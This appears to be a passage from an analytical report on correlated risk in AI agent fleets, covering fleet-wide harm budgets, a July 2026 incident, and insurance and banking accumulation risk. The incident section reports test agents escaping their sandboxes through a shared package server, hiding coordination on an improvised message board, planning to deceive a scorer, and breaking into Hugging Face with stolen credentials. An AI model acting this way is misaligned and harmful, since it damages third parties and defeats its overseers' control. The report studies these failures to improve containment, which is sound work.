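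The market would have circuit breakers that respond to changes across the whole population, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents or one group taking an unusual share of the computing power. A mild response would raise the cost of transactions or slow particular agents. The most severe would pause all non-essential activity until overseers understood what was happening. To stop an agent completely, the system would also have to track and stop any tasks the agent had passed to others. Each agent would carry an identity tied to a verified legal owner, which would make it harder to replace a banned account with a new one.

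Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents might learn the thresholds and keep their activity just below them, so the operator should keep some of the triggers secret. They also warn that whoever controls the central system could misuse it. Their design relies on several layers of protection whose failures are "largely uncorrelated", and they suggest that weaker AI systems might supervise stronger ones. But if the supervisors and the agents come from the same family of models, they may miss the same problems, as Kim and colleagues found with models that judged other models' answers. Tomašev and colleagues report no trial of the framework and acknowledge that many of the measures still need development.

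A simpler shared control already exists for managing load. *HiveMind* (2026) describes a program that sits between a group of agents and the model provider, and pauses the agents when their shared quota is nearly exhausted. It raises the number of simultaneous requests in small steps and halves it when the service is overloaded, a rule borrowed from internet traffic control. One program can therefore slow a whole group of agents. But HiveMind measures load, so it would not slow a group that was deleting the wrong files at a normal pace.

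### A simulated budget for irreversible harm

In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) used a simulation to measure how well a fleet-wide limit on harm works. Fifty agents buy supplies for one company, which can tolerate $250,000 of irrecoverable loss over the period. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000 and is limited in how often it can order. A false bargain or a price alert can lead many agents to buy at once.

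Under the shared budget, a program outside the agents' control estimates how much of each order the company might fail to recover. It adds this estimate to a running total and rejects any order that would take the total above $250,000. The estimate is 52% of the order's value, which is deliberately cautious compared with the average loss of 25%. If every order is for $20,000, each adds $10,400 to the total, so the budget allows 24 orders. The company then loses an average of $5,000 per order, or $120,000 in total.

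Per-agent limits failed in all 300 runs with 50 agents, while the shared budget held in every run. The gap widened as the number of agents grew.

| Agents | Average loss with limits on each agent | Average loss with a shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within $250,000 | About $120,000 |
| 50 | $600,000 | About $120,000 |
| 200 | $2.4 million | About $120,000 |
| 1,000 | $12 million | About $120,000 |

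The comparison partly reflects generous limits on each agent, since 50 orders of $50,000 come to $2.5 million. But lower limits would not work well either. An equal share of the budget would be $5,000 per agent, and a typical $15,000 order carries a charge of $7,800, so most agents could not place even one order.

Mohammadi also tested a circuit breaker that halts the fleet once the observed loss reaches $250,000. With instant information, the final loss was 3% over the limit. When the information was delayed by as long as the burst of buying lasted, the final loss was 2.2 times the limit. A rollback has the same weakness, because the provider acts only after it has seen the harm.

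The budget allowed all the routine orders before the burst but only 14% of those during it, and later orders had to wait until the budget refilled. One faulty group of agents can therefore use up the budget that the other groups share with it. Giving each group its own smaller budget within the total raised the share of work that an unaffected group completed from 48% to 89%.

Correlation can also make the budget fail, because the 52% charge is based on the assumption that recoveries on different orders are independent. Suppose the event that triggers the buying also makes orders harder to cancel, so that the average loss rises from 25% to 75%. The 24 orders in the example then lose $360,000, although the running total is still below $250,000. In the simulation, such an event pushed the loss over the limit in 59% of runs. Raising the charges after the event began helped only if it was done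 almost immediately. With a delay of a tenth of the burst, 39% of runs still exceeded the limit, and with a delay of a fifth, raising the charges made no difference.

Mohammadi examined records of agents from two public test suites to check whether agents act together. In one suite, agents working on different tasks encountered the same malicious instruction hidden in a shared resource. On average, 84% of them took the same kind of outside action, such as sending or deleting something. This suggests that differences between tasks offer limited protection against a shared attack. The figure may overstate the attack's effect, because the categories of action are broad and some agents might have sent a message without the attack.

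No operator has tested the budget in a working system. The accounting took under three millionths of a second on one machine, but a real fleet would need a record that survives crashes and stays consistent across many servers. Some harms also have no obvious dollar value, and a dollar budget would not have counted GPT-4o's flattery.

The budget also applies to only one customer, so it does not limit the combined losses of many customers' fleets. The model's provider is in the best position to enforce a limit across all of them, but it would need to know how much loss each customer's actions could cause, and it usually sees only the requests.

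## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident: separate sandboxes, shared discoveries

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. OpenAI was running the agents itself to test their hacking skill. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, and OpenAI did not intend the agents to contact one another or reach the open internet. They did both through a server they all used.

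OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) appeared the same day and reconstructs events from the agents' messages and transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI.

### What each agent had to itself and what all of them shared

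The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must use a particular vulnerability in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous requests.

OpenAI confined each agent to its own container, a closed environment with a command line and other tools. Network controls blocked the agent from connecting directly to the internet. Each agent also had a limited budget for its task, though some budgets allowed several days of work.

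Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI had the containers fetch packages from its own copy of Artifactory, a commercial package server, instead of from public sites. Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate, so agents could see traces of what others had fetched. Until early July, many agents also logged in with the same credential.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. During part of the research model's training, agents could already exchange messages through Artifactory. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using such improvised channels, so every copy of the model started with the same tendency to use them.

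Many agents also had tasks that nobody could solve. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the intended vulnerability. In OpenAI's own tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. Impossible tasks were a common cause because they gave many agents the same reason to look for a way around the test.

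### Warnings in May and June

The agents began passing messages during training. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on Artifactory asking others to upload the file. Other agents found the note and added their own, using the shared credential OpenAI had given them. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet through Artifactory. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.

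On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the test and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

The agents carried on until their traffic made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered that the agents had taken control of the server. Over the next two days, it rebuilt Artifactory, which erased the messages. It also removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the weakness the agents had used. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the message board's significance. The repair dealt with a flaw in one server, but the agents still shared a server, used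 the same models and faced the same impossible tasks.

OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and the repair lasted a day at most. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent reached an outside website. By that afternoon, agents were leaving messages on Artifactory again, using a new method that required only permission to install packages.

### From a cheat for the test to an intrusion

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents after the restart. The main message board began late on 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

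Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out a general way to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They didn't use it because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the cheat would have earned full marks. Instead, one false assumption drawn from one document led hundreds of agents to look for ways to deceive the check they expected.

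Some of them searched Hugging Face for information about the scorer. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials left in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a weakness that exposed data from one of the company's servers. Another agent reproduced the result and shared it, and hundreds more abandoned other projects to join in. By the afternoon, agents could run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling a single process to having administrator-level access in several groups of servers.

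About 700 agents took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues looked at the 533 agents that were active on the board during its main phase and had been there for at least four hours before it started. Over 90% of them quickly joined, although some may have taken part only briefly.

The agents ran code on 41 of the processes that serve Hugging Face's datasets, obtained credentials for its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. On the way, they took over a customer's program hosted by the cloud computing company Modal. Hugging Face described "tens of thousands of automated actions" when it disclosed the break-in on 16 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or products.

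The attack slowed before OpenAI knew about it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. By then or soon after, all eleven agents that the investigators identified as the main coordinators had stopped running. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process shut many of them down, but could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

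OpenAI's tests were still running on 19 July, when agents built on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left on Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. A security tool reported unusual activity at about noon UTC, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later. They connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July. The correction lag was 11 days counted from the first outside connection after the restart, or 22 days counted from the June alert.

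### What 1,000 agents can find together

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even in a very long run. Simple arithmetic shows how large the advantage of sharing can be.

Suppose an intrusion takes three steps, and an agent working alone has a 1% chance of discovering how to do each one before its budget runs out. Only one agent in a million will complete all three. If 1,000 agents try separately, there is a 0.1% chance that any of them succeeds. If they share what they find, only one agent has to discover each step, and the group almost certainly completes all three.

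| Number of agents | Chance that any succeeds, working separately | Chance that the group succeeds, sharing discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.99% |

The calculation treats the agents' attempts as independent, but attempts by copies of one model are unlikely to be. If 1,000 copies try only as many different ideas as 100 independent agents would, the group's chance of success is 25% rather than 99.99%. That is still about 250 times the chance for 1,000 agents working separately.

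Similarity also helps the group, because copies can easily use one another's discoveries. Agents often understood messages that seem too terse to make sense on their own. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

A lone agent cannot learn what happens after it submits an answer, because its run ends there. Agents on the board arranged for information to reach the others after they themselves had submitted. Some also agreed to experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing. When one agent tried an action that might crash its container and then went silent, others told everyone not to repeat it, and the group lost one agent to a mistake that many isolated agents might each have made.

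The agents also divided the work. One agent coordinated several large projects and sent hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed parts of these on. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Agents adopted conventions for claiming a job, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. After some cases of mistaken identity, 19 agents published cryptographic keys so that others could verify who had written a message.

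The evidence that this coordination helped is incomplete. Nobody gave lone agents the same problems for comparison, and the group never found a general way past the check the agents imagined. Agents wasted effort on false theories and sometimes overwrote one another's work. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge they cannot tell how much of the coordination advanced the agents' goals and how much distracted from them. It is clearer how the Hugging Face credentials and knowledge of the first weakness spread, because the investigators could trace one agent's discovery to hundreds of others.

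### Why the budgets did not contain the group

Each agent's budget limited how much work it could do, but its results stayed on the board after it stopped. The agent that started the board gave its notes to a second agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The second agent became the coordinator and could continue the research without repeating the earlier work.

An agent near the end of its budget also had little to lose by trying something that might crash its container, because it was unlikely to solve its task anyway. The coordinator assigned long-running agents to find such agents and persuade them to run experiments.

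Smaller budgets would probably have reduced the number of agents involved. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board if they could reason for longer. But cutting budgets reduces a group's chance of success less than a single agent's. Suppose that halving the budgets in the example halves the number of agents on the board to 500 and halves each agent's chance of discovering a step to 0.5%. A lone agent's chance of completing all three steps falls by seven-eighths, but the group's chance falls only from 99.99% to about 77%.

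A fleet-wide cap on computing would not have measured the harm either, since copying a stolen credential takes hardly any computing. Monitoring Artifactory would have been more useful. The part of the server that held the main board contained about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it on 20 July, and about 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files that agents had sent one another. From an initial inspection, Wijk and colleagues judged that fewer than 5% of the rest came from legitimate use. A count of entries on the server could have shown the size of this traffic, which no single container's records would have revealed.

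### The case for treating the incident as an outlier

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. Several facts support this.

Most of the agents never joined the attack. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000, no more than 6% used the board and no more than 3.5% attacked Hugging Face. But these overall rates are misleading because joining depended heavily on contact with other agents. An operator who tested agents one at a time could measure a low rate of serious misconduct and miss that over 90% would join an attack once they were part of a group.

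At least one agent described the activity as malicious in its written reasoning and refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. Such cases were rare, and the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human, although a handful considered it. Individual refusals are also a weak limit once a discovery has been shared with the other agents. If 90% of the 533 agents had refused, about 53 would still have taken part, with access to the credentials and method already on the board.

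OpenAI's strongest point about the models is that most of the activity came from one experimental model, which it never intended to release and whose training had encouraged persistence and collaboration. Other models could still use what it discovered. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent read private data with a credential from the board, and another reproduced the method for running commands on Hugging Face's servers. The agents that regained control of Artifactory on 19 July ran on a third model. Using several models may reduce the number of agents that start an attack, but it doesn't prevent agents running on different models from using the same stolen password.

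The agents also lacked the safeguards in OpenAI's products. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave a model the standing instructions and supporting software from Codex, its coding product. The company reports that the model's tendency to compromise systems outside its task fell to less than 1% of the earlier level. OpenAI also tested a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen, and found it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined.

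A hundredfold reduction would matter even more for a group than for a single agent. In the example, cutting the number of agents on the board from 1,000 to 10 lowers the group's chance of success from 99.99% to 0.09%. But a fleet 100 times as large would bring the number back to 1,000 if all its agents could share discoveries, and companies run far more agents for customers than for tests. OpenAI's figures also come from its own early experiments, and the company gives no separate rate for agents that have already found a board where others are encouraging them to join.

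Other developers may face some of the same conditions. ExploitGym is a published test, so any company that runs it unchanged gives its models the same impossible tasks. The test can therefore be a common cause of failure for models from different developers, even if they share no training or servers. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports that other companies' agents have improvised message boards.

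### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI gave the three investigators six days on its premises, spread over three visits. It limited their examination to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. Their scope excluded the events during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its response and its planned remedies. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or verify its claims.

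The investigators first checked about 285 transcripts and found that these covered only a minority of the activity. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, bringing the total to about 1,300. Tests on a sample of messages suggest that this set includes the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board, although parts of some transcripts are missing. The investigators could not run the research model because OpenAI had shut it down.

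About 7% of the transcripts contain false records that agents created while experimenting with ways to deceive the scorer. The investigators found only small, obvious ones but could not rule out subtler ones.

A larger weakness is that Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read, so they relied on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, summarise them and classify behaviour, and checked some of the results by hand. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. Kim and colleagues found the same problem when models judged similar models' answers. This weakness affects conclusions about the agents' motives and restraint more than the message counts.

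OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published account, and removed some figures, including the sizes of the agents' budgets. The investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing, except where they note it. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge knowing that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again.

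The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions to the test, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly looking for information about the scorer. They analysed 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or earlier attempts, so most showed both. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass the test by cheating.

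### OpenAI's remedies

The measures that OpenAI announced include stronger limits on each agent and new limits on what agents share.

| Measure | What it limits |
|---|---|
| A virtual machine around high-risk code | Each agent |
| No direct or indirect internet access for high-risk runs, apart from a cached service for specific tasks | Each agent |
| Automated monitoring of an agent's reasoning and actions | Each agent |
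| Removing Artifactory from research containers, and isolating or replacing other supporting services | Shared services |
| Separate network controls around whole groups of servers | Shared network |
| Training models to resist manipulation through unverified channels | The shared model |
| A tool to halt tests by type of agent or task across the company | The whole fleet |

The virtual machines and network controls make it harder for an agent to leave its sandbox, but agents can still exchange discoveries if they find a service they share. Removing Artifactory closed the channel they used in July. The cached internet service that some runs may still use is also shared, so OpenAI will have to make sure one agent cannot leave information there for another. OpenAI plans to treat unauthorised coordination between agents as a reason to escalate an alert.

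Training changes every copy of a model at once, which can improve them all or, as with the research model, make them all worse. OpenAI says it will now intervene in a training run when misconduct passes set thresholds. This would help only if its monitoring detects the misconduct before training rewards it.

The new rule for responding to alerts may make the most difference. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting serious misconduct. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity. In June, staff knew about the message board and let the run continue. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Pausing the activity within an hour would then have been fast enough to prevent the breach, because almost 12 hours passed between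 the first exposure of data from Hugging Face's servers and the first command an agent ran on them.

The tool for halting tests across the company is still in development. It would act as a fleet-wide limit, and a false alarm would do much less harm in an internal test than in a product with millions of users.

None of the listed measures is specifically meant to find impossible tasks before a run begins. OpenAI withdrew ExploitGym, and it says it tries to fix faulty tasks in training, though the number of tasks makes this difficult. An easy partial check would be to look up whether any model had ever solved a task before giving agents several days to work on it. OpenAI could then set shorter time limits for the 198 tasks that no model had solved.

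## Insurers and bank supervisors: limits per policy and per firm

When a fault in a shared model harms many companies at once, insurers may have to pay for some of the losses. Every insurance policy has a per-instance limit on how much money the insurer will pay under it. Accumulation risk is insurers' term for the chance that one cause produces claims on many policies.

A policy limit caps what the insurer pays but does not cap the harm. If a faulty agent does $3 million of damage to a company with a $1 million policy, the company bears the other $2 million.

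### Ten thousand policies of $1 million

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies with a limit of $1 million each, and every policyholder has a 1% chance a year of claiming the full amount. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay 100 claims a year, or $100 million, with a standard deviation of about $10 million. If it charges $13,000 per policy, it collects $130 million a year, and claims exceed that in fewer than one year in 500. It has promised up to $10 billion in total but will almost never have to pay more than a small fraction of that.

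Suppose a tenth of the policyholders run agents on the same model, and a fault in the model costs each of these 1,000 companies $1 million. The insurer owes $1 billion for this fault alone, nearly eight times what it collected that year, even though no claim exceeds its policy's limit.

If such a fault occurs once in 100 years, it adds only $10 million a year to the expected claims. But the insurer has to be able to pay $1 billion whenever the fault occurs, and the investors who provide that money want a return, which at 8% a year is $80 million. The insurer would have to charge each of the 1,000 exposed companies an extra $10,000 a year for expected claims and $80,000 a year for keeping the money available. Few companies would pay $90,000 a year for $1 million of cover against an event that occurs once a century. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Underwriting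 the Agent Economy* that more variable losses require insurers to hold much more capital, even if the expected loss stays the same.

Insurers can bear a single very large loss more easily than the same total spread across thousands of small policies, because they can foresee the large loss when they sign the policy. Several insurers usually share the cover, so a $400 million loss might cost ten of them $40 million each. Nobody negotiates the total for the small policies, which different staff may have sold in different years.

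Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said in the Financial Times in November 2025 that the industry could handle one $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*. This is a professional judgement, and it combines the number of claims with their total value. Ten thousand claims of $40,000 also come to $400 million, and insurers could probably pay them, though they might not have enough staff to assess so many at once. At $1 million each, 10,000 claims would come to $10 billion.

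### Counting what the policies share

An insurer can track accumulation by recording which models, cloud services and tools each policyholder depends on, then adding up the policy limits of all those who depend on the same one. It can also cap that total. If it decides to risk no more than $300 million on any one model provider, it stops selling $1 million policies to that provider's customers after the 300th. The cap is a fleet-wide limit, at least for the insurer's own policies, and it takes effect before any loss.

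Insurers rarely have the information they need. Trout and colleagues list the figures that would help, such as the share of deployed agents that rely on the same three model providers, and conclude that nobody tracks them systematically. They report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments, so the largest must have more than a quarter. If the 10,000 policyholders in the example each used one model and were divided among providers in those proportions, the largest provider would supply the model for at least 2,600 of them. But a fault is unlikely to harm all of a provider's customers. The flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, reached most ChatGPT users but probably gave few of them grounds for a lawsuit.

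Most application developers also keep a backup with a second provider, according to Trout and colleagues, which reduces the chance that all applications stop together. The backup works when a model goes offline, but nothing triggers the switch if the model keeps returning plausible wrong answers.

Exposure to AI is harder to count because much of it is "silent": it falls under ordinary policies that neither include nor exclude AI. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026. An insurer that never asked about AI cannot add up these policies by model provider. One company may also hold separate policies for cyberattacks, professional mistakes and its directors' liability, and a single agent failure could lead to claims on all three.

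A change in the law can also be a common cause, even when no supplier is involved. If a court rules that companies are liable for a kind of AI error that nobody had successfully sued over before, every policyholder whose system makes that error becomes riskier to insure on the same day. Trout and colleagues point out that unexpected changes in legal doctrine contributed to the near collapse of the US liability insurance market in the 1980s.

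### Which limits apply to the whole portfolio

Many policies have an aggregate limit, which caps what the insurer pays for all of one policyholder's claims in a year. Suppose a company's AI agent gives the same bad advice to 300 customers, who each claim $50,000, or $15 million in total. A limit of $1 million per claim would not reduce the insurer's payment, because each claim is well below it. An annual aggregate limit of $5 million would reduce the payment to $5 million. If the policy also has an aggregation clause, which treats losses with a common cause as one claim, the insurer would pay $1 million.

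Aggregate limits, like the customer-wide spending caps that model providers set, leave the total across all customers uncapped. In the example of 10,000 policies, an aggregate limit of $1 million on each would not reduce the $1 billion bill. Munich Re, a large German insurer, sells a product that backs companies' guarantees about how well their AI performs, with a limit on each guarantee. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that the product's regular reporting could reveal a cluster of failures early, but that the product doesn't solve the problem for the market as a whole.

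Reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, can cover part of the loss. The insurer might buy a contract that pays up to $500 million once losses from one event pass $200 million. After the $1 billion fault, the reinsurer pays $500 million and the insurer keeps the first $200 million and the last $300 million. But a reinsurer sells such contracts to many insurers. If the same fault hits 20 of them equally hard, the reinsurer owes $10 billion, even though each contract is limited to $500 million. According to cash.ch, the reinsurer Swiss Re warns that one outage can bring claims from otherwise unrelated policyholders in several lines of business.

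Insurers can pass some of this risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money in advance, receive interest, and lose the money if a defined event happens. For AI, that event is hard to define. A bond that pays when a provider is offline for 12 hours would have paid nothing for GPT-4o's flattery, because the service stayed online. Leung and colleagues find no accepted measure that such a bond could use for AI.

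They judge insurability by six criteria and conclude that dependence on a few models mainly fails two of them, independence of losses and an affordable price. They also call the maximum loss unbounded, which is too strong for insurers, because policy limits add up to a definite figure, just as caps of c on each of N copies add up to Nc. But this figure may be far larger than anyone's capital, and insurers don't know what it is for policies that never mention AI.

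Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found no product publicly offered to cover accumulated losses across many insurers. Three people coded each combination from public material, so the comparison shows what insurers advertise rather than what they would pay.

Exclusions are the bluntest way to limit a portfolio's losses. The insurer removes a cause of loss from every policy, which reduces its exposure to that cause to zero and leaves policyholders to bear the losses.

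### The requests to exclude AI

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the US insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion covered "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even as a minor part of a product, according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*. AIG told regulators that it had no plans to use its exclusions immediately but wanted the option.

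In January 2026, Verisk, whose forms are the basis of most US liability policies, issued a standard optional exclusion for injury, property damage and advertising claims that arise from generative AI. WR Berkley's form goes further. According to the newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence, it removes coverage under three kinds of liability policy for any claim that arises from anyone's use, deployment or development of AI.

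Accumulation risk justifies a narrower exclusion than a blanket one. If a company's chatbot misquotes a price because the company gave it an outdated list, the mistake is no more correlated with other companies' mistakes than a clerk's would be, so an insurer can pool the risk in the ordinary way. Trout and colleagues suggest excluding losses caused by failures of the upstream model provider, which removes the correlated losses and leaves the rest insured. But the insurer then has to prove where a failure began, which it often can't do without detailed logs of the agent's actions. A blanket exclusion is much easier to enforce, which may explain its appeal. Insurers also have reasons to avoid AI that are unrelated to correlation, such as a lack of past claims to base prices on.

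Policies that explicitly cover AI currently have low limits, in the tens of millions of dollars, and often exclude large outages at model providers. With such an exclusion, a company that depends on one model is not covered for the event most likely to affect it and other companies at the same time.

### A $100 billion scenario

The most prominent warning about these gaps is a July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues. It came from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents and employs Trout and several co-authors. Other co-authors include staff of insurers, brokers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI, although the report states that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim.

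In the report's worst case, a disaster causing about $100 billion in direct damage costs the US economy several trillion dollars over five years, because insurers withdraw cover, companies stop adopting AI and investors pull out. The report compares this with the aftermath of the 11 September 2001 attacks, when insurers stopped covering terrorism and the loss of cover grounded airlines and halted construction projects until the government stepped in.

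The comparison with the 2001 attacks is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the loss in the AI scenario. By the report's figures, the attacks cost about $150 billion in total at 2026 prices, including $56 billion for lost lives and property. The total was less than three times the direct loss, whereas in the AI scenario it is at least 20 times the direct loss. Government help limited the damage in 2001, and the ratio might have been higher without it, but the case gives little reason to expect a factor of 20. Rosanes points out in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that the $100 billion is a scenario, not a forecast.

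PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry call the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. AIUC profits if companies decide that their existing policies are inadequate, which is a good reason to discount its estimates of the size of the gap. Its incentive doesn't change how losses add up across policies, however, and the insurers that asked to exclude AI acted on a similar worry even though it meant giving up business.

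AIUC also compared an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use and found that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, which does not help its case. The company calls the data too noisy for strong conclusions. Like Waymo's crash statistics, the figure also measures the average rate of failure rather than how often failures happen together.

Trout and colleagues use nuclear power as a model for covering the largest losses. Under a US law, ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of damage from a reactor accident, the owners of all reactors jointly pay up to about $13 billion more, and the government backs the rest. The middle layer makes every operator liable for any operator's accident, which gives each a reason to care about the others' safety. AI developers could form a similar pool, but it would offer weaker protection if one flaw caused accidents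 at several members at once, because the members meant to cover each other's losses would also have their own to pay for.

### Concentration and correlation

Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026) summarises a University of St. Gallen study, commissioned by the insurer Zurich, that distinguishes concentration from correlation. Concentration means that organisations depend on the same supplier, model or infrastructure, so one interruption affects them all. The study uses correlation more narrowly than this report has so far, to mean that separate systems fail in similar ways because they have similar data, designs or assumptions, even without a common supplier.

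A ceiling on exposure to each model provider doesn't cap the loss from an error that several providers' models share. Suppose an insurer accepts at most $500 million of exposure to each provider and reaches that ceiling with two of them. If one provider fails, the insurer loses at most $500 million. If both providers' models misjudge the same kind of loan application, it could lose $1 billion while staying within its ceilings. The study expects such patterns to appear gradually, in claims, complaints and lawsuits against companies that seem unconnected, so there may be no single event to notice. A reinsurance contract that pays for losses "from one event" might therefore not pay.

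The researchers interviewed 50 people between July and September 2026, and 36 of them were managers at Zurich. The study mostly records what one insurer's staff believe, though they include people who handle claims and assess risks. Its second mechanism has better support from the tests in which different companies' models chose the same wrong answers far more often than they would by chance. Those tests counted errors rather than financial losses, and nobody has shown how often shared errors lead to claims.

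Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the same university, draws a similar distinction between what insurers can and cannot cover. Homeland Security Newswire describes his paper, *Understanding AI Risk*, in *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. He considers certain liability claims and cyberattacks that use AI manageable, as well as operational errors with clear causes and limited losses. Failures that hit many organisations at once are much harder to insure, as are losses for which nobody is clearly responsible. He recommends narrowly defined cover, low limits and prices based on scenarios.

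Eling also examined four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits, in which cases grew by 29.7% to 62.2% a year. He warns against reading these rates as estimates of insured losses, because more people now use AI and report its failures.

Insurers have received few AI-related claims so far. IT-Online reports that the insurer Allianz Commercial is tracking claims worth millions of euros, including some over vehicle accidents blamed on faulty AI safety systems and shareholder lawsuits over misleading statements about AI. Allianz thinks these cases could cost the whole industry about $100 million. AI would not yet rank among the 20 largest causes of loss for commercial insurers, although businesses that Allianz surveyed ranked it as their second-biggest worry for 2026.

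| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Insurers could bear one $400 million loss but not thousands of related claims | An Aon executive's judgement |
| More than 90% of exposure to AI agents is silent | An estimate cited by Trout and colleagues |
| A disaster could cause $100 billion of direct damage | A scenario by the same authors |
| Different AI systems may fail alike | 50 interviews, mostly at Zurich |
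| AI incidents and lawsuits are rising by 30–62% a year | Counts of reported cases, without their cost |
| AI is not among the top 20 causes of loss | Allianz's claims data |

Only the last row comes from claims records, which may undercount AI losses because insurers file many of them under older categories such as cyber or product liability. The claims Allianz describes are separate disputes, and in none of them did one model's fault produce claims from hundreds of policyholders, so insurers have no loss data from which to estimate the correlation.

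### Two banks and two assets

Bank supervisors face a related problem, because they have traditionally judged the safety of each bank separately. Prudent banks diversify, spreading their money over several kinds of asset so that no single fall in price is ruinous. Beale, Rand and colleagues showed in *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011) that if all banks diversify in the same way, each becomes safer but they become more likely to fail together.

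A simple version has two banks and two assets, A and B, whose prices move independently. Suppose that each year an asset has a 4% chance of losing 40% of its value and a 1% chance of losing 80%. A bank fails if it loses more than 30% of its money.

If one bank holds only A and the other only B, a loss on either asset ruins the bank that holds it. Each bank has a 5% chance of failing, and both fail in one year in 400.

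Suppose instead that both banks put half their money in each asset. A 40% fall in one asset then costs them only 20% of their money, which they survive. They fail if either asset loses 80% or if both lose 40% in the same year, which gives each bank a 2.15% chance of failing. That is less than half the chance it had before. But the banks now own the same assets, so whenever one fails the other does too, and joint failures are almost nine times as common.

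| How the banks invest | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| One holds A, the other holds B | 5% | 0.25% |
| Both hold half A and half B | 2.15% | 2.15% |
| One holds 70% A and 30% B, the other the reverse | 1.2% | 0.25% |

With these numbers, the banks should hold separate assets rather than identical mixtures if a joint failure costs more than five times as much as a single one. A joint failure costs more because it leaves no surviving bank to take over the customers and go on lending.

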